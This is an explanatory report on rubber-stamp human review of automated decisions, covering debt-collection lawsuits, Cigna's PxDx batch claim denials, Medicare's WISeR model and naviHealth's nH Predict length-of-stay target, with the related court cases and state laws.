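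The firm replied that consumer debt cases are simple, that debt collection is a competitive business, and that its standardized method was its "secret sauce." McNulty ruled that the firm had broken the law by filing the complaint without real review by a lawyer, though he did not object to the automation itself.

### What a lawyer's signature implies

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits false or misleading statements in collecting a debt. Courts developed the "meaningful involvement" test from this rule, reasoning that a lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has considered the case. If none has, the signature is misleading even if the debtor owes the full amount.

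Courts first developed the test for collection letters. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a woman received a letter, bearing a copy of a lawyer's signature, about a $9.42 magazine debt. The collection agency sent about a million such letters a year for the publisher. The lawyer had approved the form letter but had not looked at the debtors' files, and an appeals court found the letters misleading. The lawyer in *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002) did look at the data, for perhaps a few seconds per account, to catch gaps and errors. He also lost, because he had not judged for himself whether each debt was valid.

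In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), which applied the test to a lawsuit, the judge held that the lawyer should at least have read the credit card agreement and the client's own collection files, and that checks by paralegals or another law firm were no substitute. Under McNulty's less specific version, the lawyer must have drafted the complaint or reviewed it carefully, and must have made a reasonable enough inquiry to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim. McNulty set no minimum time, but held that Gulko had met neither requirement.

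Pressler appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint brief supporting Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard," as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). In 2016 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding that question, so that the district court could first determine whether Bock had suffered the kind of concrete injury that a federal lawsuit requires. The district court then ruled for Bock again, according to *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* in insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors.

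insideARM's *CFPB Files Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* pointed out that the consumer bureau's position was no surprise, because the bureau was already suing Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia collection firm. The bureau's 2014 complaint alleged that one Hanna lawyer had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years, or about 260 every working day. The firm settled for $3.1 million, so the allegation never went to trial.

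### Were the errors only technical?

Pressler's lawyer told the appeals court that the firm had sued the right person for the right amount in the right place, according to insideARM's *Are We Closer to Understanding Meaningful*. Mortgage servicers could make a similar defense, and the regulators' 2011 findings partly support it. Examiners reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that servicers generally had documents proving their right to foreclose. Some affidavits gave figures that differed from the servicer's records, but these errors look more like carelessness than an effort to inflate debts, because the gap was typically under $500 and slightly fewer than half of the errors went against the borrower.

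However, the examiners did not reconstruct each loan's payment history, so they may not have caught payments that a servicer had misapplied before the default. In a smaller check, HUD OIG examined 36 Chase affidavits. The bank could produce records to support the amounts in only four, and three of those were wrong. Some of the other records were missing because Chase's software had overwritten account histories when it applied insurance payments.

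Regulators stopped the consultants' review for 15 of the 16 servicers, starting in January 2013, because it was taking too long and had not found widespread financial injury. Instead, the servicers agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to all 4.4 million borrowers, harmed or not, and to provide about $6.1 billion in other help. *Foreclosure Review* (2014), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, judged the cash amount generally reasonable. But Representative Maxine Waters argued that the OCC did not know how much damage the servicers had done, according to American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews*.

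By the end of 2012 the consultants had finished reviewing 103,820 files, or 14% of those selected. They found a servicer error in 8.9% of these and harm that qualified for compensation in 4.5%, according to the OCC's *Foreclosure-Related Consent Orders Status Report* (2014). The rate of harmful errors ranged from 0.6% at one servicer to 23.9% at another, and many of these errors involved small fees. At EverBank, whose consultant got much further, 22% of mortgages had errors that required compensation, but 97% of those errors involved relatively small fees. OneWest, the only servicer that continued its review, owed money to 5.6% of its borrowers, an average of about $790 each.

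The defense therefore holds for most of the borrowers whose files the consultants finished. But 4.5% of those files is about 4,700 households, and some of the errors weren't about fees. Regulators found a small number of foreclosures that should never have gone ahead, because the borrower was legally protected as a member of the military, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had been approved for a trial loan modification. A signer who compared only the balances would have missed all of these. Stephan also signed affidavits about borrowers' military service, using the same routine as for the others. When Bradbury's lawyer asked Stephan whether his summary judgment affidavits mentioned loan modifications, Stephan said he didn't know.

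## Cigna's bulk denials and the rule that a doctor must decide

In many American states, a health insurer that wants to refuse payment on medical grounds must first have one of its own doctors, known as medical directors, review the claim. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgment, according to a 2023 investigation of Cigna by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The reporters found that some of Cigna's medical directors signed tens of thousands of denials a month without opening a patient's file.

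### How PxDx worked

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, joined Cigna after 2010 to help it find savings. Insurers typically sent a doubtful claim to a nurse and then to a medical director, and former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna spent less by paying for them without review.

Muney's team listed tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. Cigna named the list PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." When a claim came in, software compared the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials electronically in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

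Muney agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He argued that the list only identified claims Cigna already had a right to deny, including some for care that could harm the patient, and that making doctors review each one would raise the cost of medicine.

Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, use software to automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but not to refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, because it was not "medically necessary," according to a letter signed by a medical director.

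Some Cigna executives doubted that such fast denials were legal. "We thought it might fall into a legal gray zone," said a former official who helped conceive the program, adding that Cigna's lawyers had approved it. If this one anonymous account is right, managers saw the conflict between the rule and the system before they adopted it. The review would then have been symbolic by design, rather than becoming so over time.

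Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to explain what the doctors did examine. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PxDx, replied that Cigna was already paying these claims before the system existed. The list could have been used both to approve the pairs that matched and to reject the rest, so we can't tell from Cigna's explanation how carefully anyone looked at the rejections.

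### Forty hours for 121,000 denials

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. That is about 100 hours of work. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which at the average speed would take about 40 hours. Two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000, so three people apparently signed most of the total. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the figures represented denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

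Reviewing the claims individually would have taken much more work. In the same months, Cigna allotted its doctors four minutes for a typical request to approve treatment in advance. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna sent its productivity reports to just over 70 doctors in all, so Muney was probably right when he said that individual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

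In 2014, Cigna decided to add autonomic nervous system testing to the PxDx list. The test costs a few hundred dollars and helps doctors find nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases. Cigna had been paying for every test without looking at the patient's file. In a company presentation, Cigna estimated that the change would let it turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It also acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience."

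With conventional processing, the change would have lost money. Even at $200 per denial, the low end of "a few hundred dollars," processing 17,800 denials would have cost $3.56 million, $1.16 million more than Cigna expected to save. Cigna could save money only if each denial cost less than $135 to process.

The doctor's time would probably have been a small part of that expense. If a medical director costs $200 an hour, four minutes would cost about $13, which would still leave most of the $135. The rest of the conventional cost presumably came from nurses' work and from obtaining and preparing records. Without those records, a longer review wouldn't have helped much. Two former Cigna doctors said PxDx claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

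Patients could appeal, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would. For the nerve test, that would be about 890 appeals a year. Cigna could review them all properly for $178,000, at $200 each, and keep most of the $2.4 million. Howrigon described how an insurer might think about it: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" This takes the earlier cost calculation to an extreme, because patients who don't appeal get no real review, and although some of them will have had tests they didn't need, nobody checked which ones.

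Van Terheyden did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

### The productivity dashboard

Cigna's doctors also reviewed more serious requests one at a time, often before the patient had been treated. Nurses looked at these first and could approve them, but they passed a request to a medical director if they wanted to deny it or weren't sure. In these reviews, the recommendation came from a person and the doctor had a file to read.

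Cigna tracked its doctors' case reviews on a monthly spreadsheet and let the doctors compare themselves with one another. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examined the spreadsheets for January and February 2022. Each type of case had a "handle time": four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five for most drug requests, and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took. Debby Day, a medical director there for more than 16 years, understood them as the maximum.

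Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the number, so the reporters worked out a formula:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

For a doctor who handled several types of cases, the reporters added up the allotted minutes before dividing. Their formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and was within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna said that the formula might be wrong and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but it did not identify any errors.

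In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70%, and warned that it could fire her if she failed. If the 2022 formula already applied, a doctor working 160 hours a month would need 1,680 prior authorizations to reach 70%, or one every 5 minutes and 43 seconds with no time for other work. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each would finish 960 and score 40%.

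The target was slightly below the median for Cigna's medical directors, so most of Day's colleagues were already meeting it. That makes the target look less extreme, but it doesn't show that they were reviewing cases well. Day said some of them kept up by pasting in the nurse's prepared denial and moving on, a practice known as "click and close." Another former medical director also used the term and admitted the practice was sometimes necessary. Cigna said it had never heard the term, would not tolerate the practice, and expected its doctors to conduct thorough and independent reviews.

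Day spent her extra time looking for mistakes and found some serious ones. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation, which Day believed would certainly have led to a denial. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the patient had injured a hip. Under the formula, Day would have earned the same credit for simply accepting the nurses' recommendations.

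The score did not measure whether decisions were right. Day and others asked how often medical directors' decisions were overturned on appeal, which would have been a rough indication, but she said nobody would tell them. When she raised the lack of a quality measure in a recorded call, her supervisor said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but "we need to get your productivity up." Day retired in 2022.

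Cigna disputed much of this account. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, though managers might discuss the figure with a doctor who was far from the norm. It also denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or handle times. However, Day's boss had written in a 2019 email that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Both statements can be true, since volume isn't the same as handle time, but a doctor with fixed hours has to work faster to raise volume.

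Cigna also objected that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial requires a closer look at the evidence, a letter and perhaps a phone call to the patient's physician. That would be a good point if the doctor had to prepare the denial from scratch, but in the cases Day described, a nurse had already written the justification for it. The other former medical director agreed that denying was far quicker. The formula gave the same credit for approvals and denials, so it rewarded whichever decision took less time, which was probably the one the nurse had prepared.

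### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in a California federal court in July 2023. In their summary for the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accused Cigna's doctors of using the system to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review." Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services went through PxDx.

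In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. He found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but he allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not sue over PxDx because it had not denied their claims. Cigna had supported this argument with a sworn statement from one of its doctors, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported.

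Patients could easily get this wrong, because a denial letter with a doctor's name on it looks much the same whether the doctor spent an hour on the claim or a second, and the insurer has the records that would show the difference. In August 2026 the two sides agreed to dismiss another plaintiff, leaving two named patients and a proposed class (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The case has not yet produced a verdict on whether signing a batch of denials counts as reviewing them.

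### What state laws require of the doctor

State legislators have passed laws on AI in insurance decisions. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's survey of these rules, describes California's SB 1120 as reinforcing the need for individualized assessments led by clinicians. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on an algorithm's determination.

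The word "solely" could allow a weak review. An insurer with a system like PxDx could argue that a doctor made the final decision, because no denial went out until a doctor signed it. A court might well reject that argument, as McNulty rejected a similar one about the lawyer who approved debt lawsuits in four seconds. But the patient would first have to find out how the doctor reviewed the claim.

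Arizona's HB 2175 is stricter. It requires clinical staff to "individually review" every denial of prior authorization, and medical directors must use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signed 50 denials at once would clearly violate a rule like this, and one who opened each file for 30 seconds might too, though that would be much harder to prove.

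Indiana's HB 1271, passed in March 2026, prohibits insurers from using automated systems to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one billed) on medical grounds unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. The law covers only downcoding, but a similar rule for denials would address the biggest weakness of PxDx, which was that doctors signed denials without the records they needed to disagree.

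On paper, these laws require more than a qualified person's signature. But they are better at preventing skipped reviews than rushed ones. Day had the patient's file, a medical license and the authority to overrule the nurse, but she still had trouble finding time for the review.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing a similar arrangement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval in advance. If they don't, the company reviews the claim after the procedure but before Medicare pays.

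The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of the money they save it. An approval therefore earns nothing. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the payment for refusing an advance request is:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*

Here *B* is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in the area has the procedure, *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, and *q* is an adjustment for quality. If *B* is $4,000 and *d* is 10%, a company with a good quality score earns $900 for each refusal. The worst possible score reduces *q* to 90%, so the company still earns $810. It could make up the difference by refusing about 11% more requests.

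By contrast, Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare's regular regional contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they don't earn more by issuing denials.

CMS argues that several safeguards offset the incentive. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, both at the company's expense. The company can earn only one payment per patient for a given procedure, and it gets nothing if it later approves the request or loses an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the program, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

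These safeguards work best when doctors persist. If a doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its full payment, even if the refusal was wrong. A formal appeal is risky because the doctor must first perform the procedure, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. If the appeal succeeds, the company returns its fee but doesn't automatically pay anything extra.

Before a company refuses a request for advance approval, CMS requires a licensed clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria. Approvals don't need a clinician. CMS expects companies to answer within three days, but its guide sets no minimum time for the review.

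Humata Health's *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI*, a presentation by one of the WISeR companies, describes how this works in practice. If the AI finds that a request meets the criteria, the system approves it without human review. Otherwise, a nurse reads an AI-written cover sheet, the relevant policy and key documents. Unless the nurse finds that the request qualifies, it goes to a physician, who reads the nurse's notes and the cover sheet and makes the final decision. Humata aims to cut clinicians' review time by more than half.

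This is a more serious process than PxDx. It directs reviewers to the requests that the software would refuse, and the cover sheet gives page references so they can check the original records. But the physician mainly reads two summaries, one by the software and one by a nurse who has already agreed with it. If both missed the same line in the patient's chart, the physician would have to look beyond the cover sheet to find it. Halving the time could just mean less searching for documents, or it could leave less time for that kind of checking.

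Figures from Texas suggest that human review there can change the outcome. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% were approved after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in a lawsuit over WISeR and in a summary by AASM, a professional society for sleep medicine. If both figures describe the same requests, human reviewers reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. Reviewers who reversed a refusal were not merely approving the software's recommendation, although some reversals may have happened because doctors supplied missing documents.

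The evidence from Washington State is less reassuring. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, the company's page for doctors, states that a board-certified physician reviews every refusal. But Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the program's guidance.

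A high refusal rate doesn't prove careless review or greed. CMS chose these procedures because it suspected many were wasteful, and paperwork problems were common in the first months. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, even though it earns nothing from approvals. EFF's records also show long delays, which can hurt even patients whose requests are eventually approved.

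WISeR's future is uncertain. A House committee approved a bill to cut off its funding, and then in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. The House bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

For now, CMS is better placed than the patients suing Cigna to find out whether the required reviews are real. It can compare the software's first recommendation with the clinician's decision and have independent doctors examine a sample of the refusals. If a company's clinicians almost never disagreed with the software but the independent doctors often did, the clinicians' licenses and signatures would be weak evidence of real review.

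## naviHealth's target for agreeing with its algorithm

naviHealth, a company that manages nursing home care for insurers, set its staff a target for how closely patients' stays should match its software's predictions. Ross and Herman (2023) revealed the target in a series for the health news site STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. After a hospital stay of three days, traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. It paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, so it saves money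 when patients leave sooner.

Insurers also have legitimate reasons to check these stays. Most patients would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection, and nursing homes have a long history of keeping people longer than necessary because they were paid for each day.

### What nH Predict estimates

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It estimates how much therapy the patient will need, what help they will need at home, and how many days they will stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted 17 days.

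The prediction reflects when similar patients left, which may not be when they were ready to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ross and Herman that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. naviHealth had not published any study of how well its predictions worked.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from managers, describes how staff use the estimate. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stays. They use nH Predict to help choose a date for checking whether the patient still qualifies for care. On that date, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records and can approve more days. If the coordinator can't establish that the patient qualifies,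 they refer the case to a medical director, who decides whether to end coverage.

naviHealth's nurse coordinators can extend a stay but cannot deny care, because only a physician can end coverage. In early 2026, about 1,500 coordinators worked on continuing stays, and naviHealth had about 122 medical directors for all its reviews. This division of authority is sensible in principle, but the target gave coordinators a reason not to extend stays.

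### The 1% target

In 2023 naviHealth expected coordinators to keep their patients' "variance" from the predicted length of stay below 1%. It calculated the figure across all of a coordinator's patients:

variance = (total actual days − total predicted days) ÷ total predicted days

The limit in 2022 had been 3%. If nH Predict allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, their combined stays could run to about 103 days under the 2022 limit and 101 under the 2023 limit.

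Because the target pools patients, a coordinator can still meet it when one patient develops an infection and needs six extra days, as long as the others leave a total of five days early. A 1% limit on each patient would allow only about four extra hours on a 17-day stay.

But pooling can't correct predictions that are too short overall. Suppose the ten patients need 110 days. A coordinator who gives them all the right amount of care will be 10% over, and can meet the target only by cutting nine days of care that patients need. The target also limits only stays that run over the prediction. If every patient left 20% early, the variance would be −20% and the coordinator would meet the target.

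Chance alone could push a coordinator over the 1% limit. Suppose the predictions average 17 days and are right on average, but the stays patients need vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator with 27 patients at a time would have about 48 stays end each month. The total days would exceed the predicted total by more than 1% in about 44% of months, and in about 30% of full years, even if every patient left on exactly the right day.

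The 2023 target included "short stays," in which a patient soon returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home. If a patient with a 20-day prediction went back to the hospital on day five, the coordinator would gain 15 days to use on other patients. naviHealth's 2022 document did not mention short stays. If the 2022 target excluded them, the change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks.

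The target could also make the predictions appear more accurate than they are. If naviHealth adds the resulting stays to its database, later predictions will be based partly on patients who left early to meet a previous one. The company declined to give details of what the database contains.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Any target for agreeing with a system has a similar problem. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 80 of them wrong. A careful reviewer overturns 70 recommendations, of which 60 were wrong and 10 were right. A careless reviewer also overturns 70, all of which were right. Both reviewers agree with the system 93% of the time, while a reviewer who accepts everything agrees 100% of the time.

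| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong decisions left | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 80 | 100% | 92% |
| Careful | 70 | 30 | 93% | 97% |
| Careless | 70 | 150 | 93% | 85% |

The reviewer who does nothing gets the best agreement rate, and the careful and careless reviewers get the same one. If *N* is the number of cases, *E* the system's errors, *f* the errors a reviewer fixes and *a* the errors the reviewer adds, then:

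agreement = 1 − (*f* + *a*) ÷ *N*

accuracy = 1 − (*E* − *f* + *a*) ÷ *N*

When a reviewer corrects one of the algorithm's errors, accuracy rises, but agreement falls by as much as it would if the reviewer had introduced a new error. A 99% agreement target would permit only ten overrides. Even if the reviewer used all ten to correct errors, 70 errors would remain and accuracy would reach only 93%.

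naviHealth added up days instead of counting decisions, so its variance is not strictly an agreement rate. But a day added because a patient couldn't yet stand raised the variance as much as a wasted day. To tell them apart, the company would need an independent judgment of how long each patient should have stayed, or at least a count of how many returned to the hospital soon after leaving.

CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, used a related measure when it tested software for approving admissions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The company counted "mistake" approvals, in which the software approved a request that CVS thought should be denied. If CVS was wrong about some of those requests, the software's correct approvals would have been counted as mistakes.

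### What former coordinators described

Ross and Herman interviewed one coordinator who had 27 patients and had recently had 40. A 40-hour week allows 89 minutes per patient for 27 patients and an hour each for 40. In that time, the coordinator had to gather records, attend meetings and talk to patients or their families, and said it was impossible to do everything correctly.

Managers also prepared coordinators for disagreement. A training document advised that if a nurse at the facility argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, coordinators should explain that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the purpose was to get evidence from the nursing home. The question is fair if coordinators are free to act on the answer, but those who accepted a good answer risked missing their target.

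Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was not the only reason. Three former case managers were interviewed about the target, and only Lynch agreed to be named.

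Lynch said her supervisor also tracked patient appeals for each coordinator and told her that hers were too high. An appeal typically kept a patient in the nursing home for several more days, so even a justified one would presumably raise the coordinator's variance as well. Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could review the case again. She said this almost always led to another denial. naviHealth responded that repeated denials can have ordinary explanations, such as the completion of a wheelchair ramp that a patient needed before going home.

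Several former employees found the algorithm useful for understanding what a patient might need. But they complained that after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020, managers began treating the algorithm's estimates as deadlines.

The former coordinators also described having less freedom than the company's filing suggests. They said they often had to request extensions and that the company refused most of them. In internal messages from 2021, coordinators complained that physicians had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

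### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1% target relied on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a coordinator missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into possible reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone.

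The documents partly support this. A performance presentation also covered caseloads and how many patients coordinators saw in person. But naviHealth listed the 1% figure among an individual coordinator's goals, and the presentation compared coordinators' monthly results with it. They met the target early in 2023 and went above it that summer.

In its 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group argued that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also agreed to produce documents showing that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

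The target could still do harm even if all of this is true. A coordinator who approves five more days adds them to the variance, but can instead refer the case and let a physician take responsibility for ending the stay. The target can therefore change which patients reach the physician, even if the physician has never heard of it. Those patients get a real second look only if the physician reads the file carefully.

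Some evidence suggests that physicians did use the predictions. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Records obtained by Ross and Herman show that a naviHealth medical director cited this figure when concluding that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative." But this was a single case, and it involved a different insurer and happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

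One of UnitedHealth's witnesses said that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing home admission to a medical director. That doesn't prove the medical directors followed the reports, and the company says the directors never relied on them to deny admission.

### Denial rates with and without the algorithm

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The staff found that UnitedHealthcare had refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

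The staff also found a presentation saying that coordinators used nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for patients leaving the hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that if this meant the algorithm decided admissions, the presentation was wrong. In another document from December 2022, a company working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to find and correct its mistakes, or to identify mistakes that were unlikely to cost it money.

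The large increase in denials was for admission to nursing homes, while the 1% target applied to how long patients stayed. The timing also fits several explanations, because UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automated tools and changing who handled the requests.

Newer figures from the health department's inspector general weaken the case that nH Predict caused the admission denials. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of nursing facility requests in June 2024, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict on these requests more than a year earlier, yet the denial rate was slightly higher than in 2022.

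naviHealth's denial rates were even higher for facilities where it says it does not use nH Predict at all. It refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Patients in these facilities need more intensive care, and the rules for admission are different, so high rates alone don't prove that the denials were wrong.

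naviHealth's other rules may matter more than this target. Until November 2023, the company barred its frontline reviewers from approving skilled nursing care for most permanent nursing home residents. The reviewers had to send these requests to physicians, who usually denied them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors still refused 40% of such requests, compared with 11% of requests for everyone else.

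### The alleged 90% error rate

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Their amended complaint in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleges that the companies knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and continued to use it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. An exhibit to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) attributes these allegations to STAT's reporting, three former naviHealth employees, the Senate investigation, and conversations with more than 150 people who believed naviHealth had denied their claims.

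The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it can't be applied to all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of them and win 90% of the appeals, reviewers reverse 180 denials and uphold 20. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980, even if every appeal was decided correctly.

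Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or may have a relative with time to make phone calls. Even if reviewers had checked every denial, the figure would not be nH Predict's error rate, because the software also makes predictions for patients whose coverage continues. To measure its accuracy, researchers would have to compare the predicted number of days with the number each patient needed.

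The inspector general's figures on nursing facility admissions have a similar limitation. In June 2024, patients or their providers appealed 18% of denials by 19 insurers, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical society for nursing home care. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its own. The 19 insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all their denials, and the other 83% include an unknown number of mistakes.

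Still, a 95% reversal rate is a bad sign. If insurers reverse almost every denial that is appealed, their first reviews are probably missing something, even if only a document. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) says in its title that the reversals raise concerns about the initial denials.

In an earlier study, the inspector general estimated errors with a better method, by having experts review a sample of denials instead of relying on appeals. The experts judged that 13% of prior authorization denials were mistaken, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). The study covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so its figure can't be applied directly to naviHealth either. A similar review of naviHealth's decisions to end nursing home stays would be much more informative than the number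 of successful appeals.

### Medicare's rules and the *Lokken* case

Medicare tightened its rules on algorithms in 2024. Insurers must base decisions on "the circumstances of the specific individual," not on software that ignores them. Medicare officials told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

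These rules concern the final decision, but naviHealth's target affected an earlier step. An insurer could have a physician reassess every patient before ending coverage and still penalize coordinators for approving extra days. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended stronger rules to prevent software from unduly influencing reviewers, warning that nurses and doctors "may face pressure to rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations.

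The *Lokken* case may produce better evidence about that pressure. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to consider whether people or the algorithm made those decisions.

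UnitedHealth objected to handing over coordinators' performance records. It argued that the records were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. It also estimated that collecting files for its 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours. It warned that the files might not explain why anyone had lost their job, since they don't include managers' notes.

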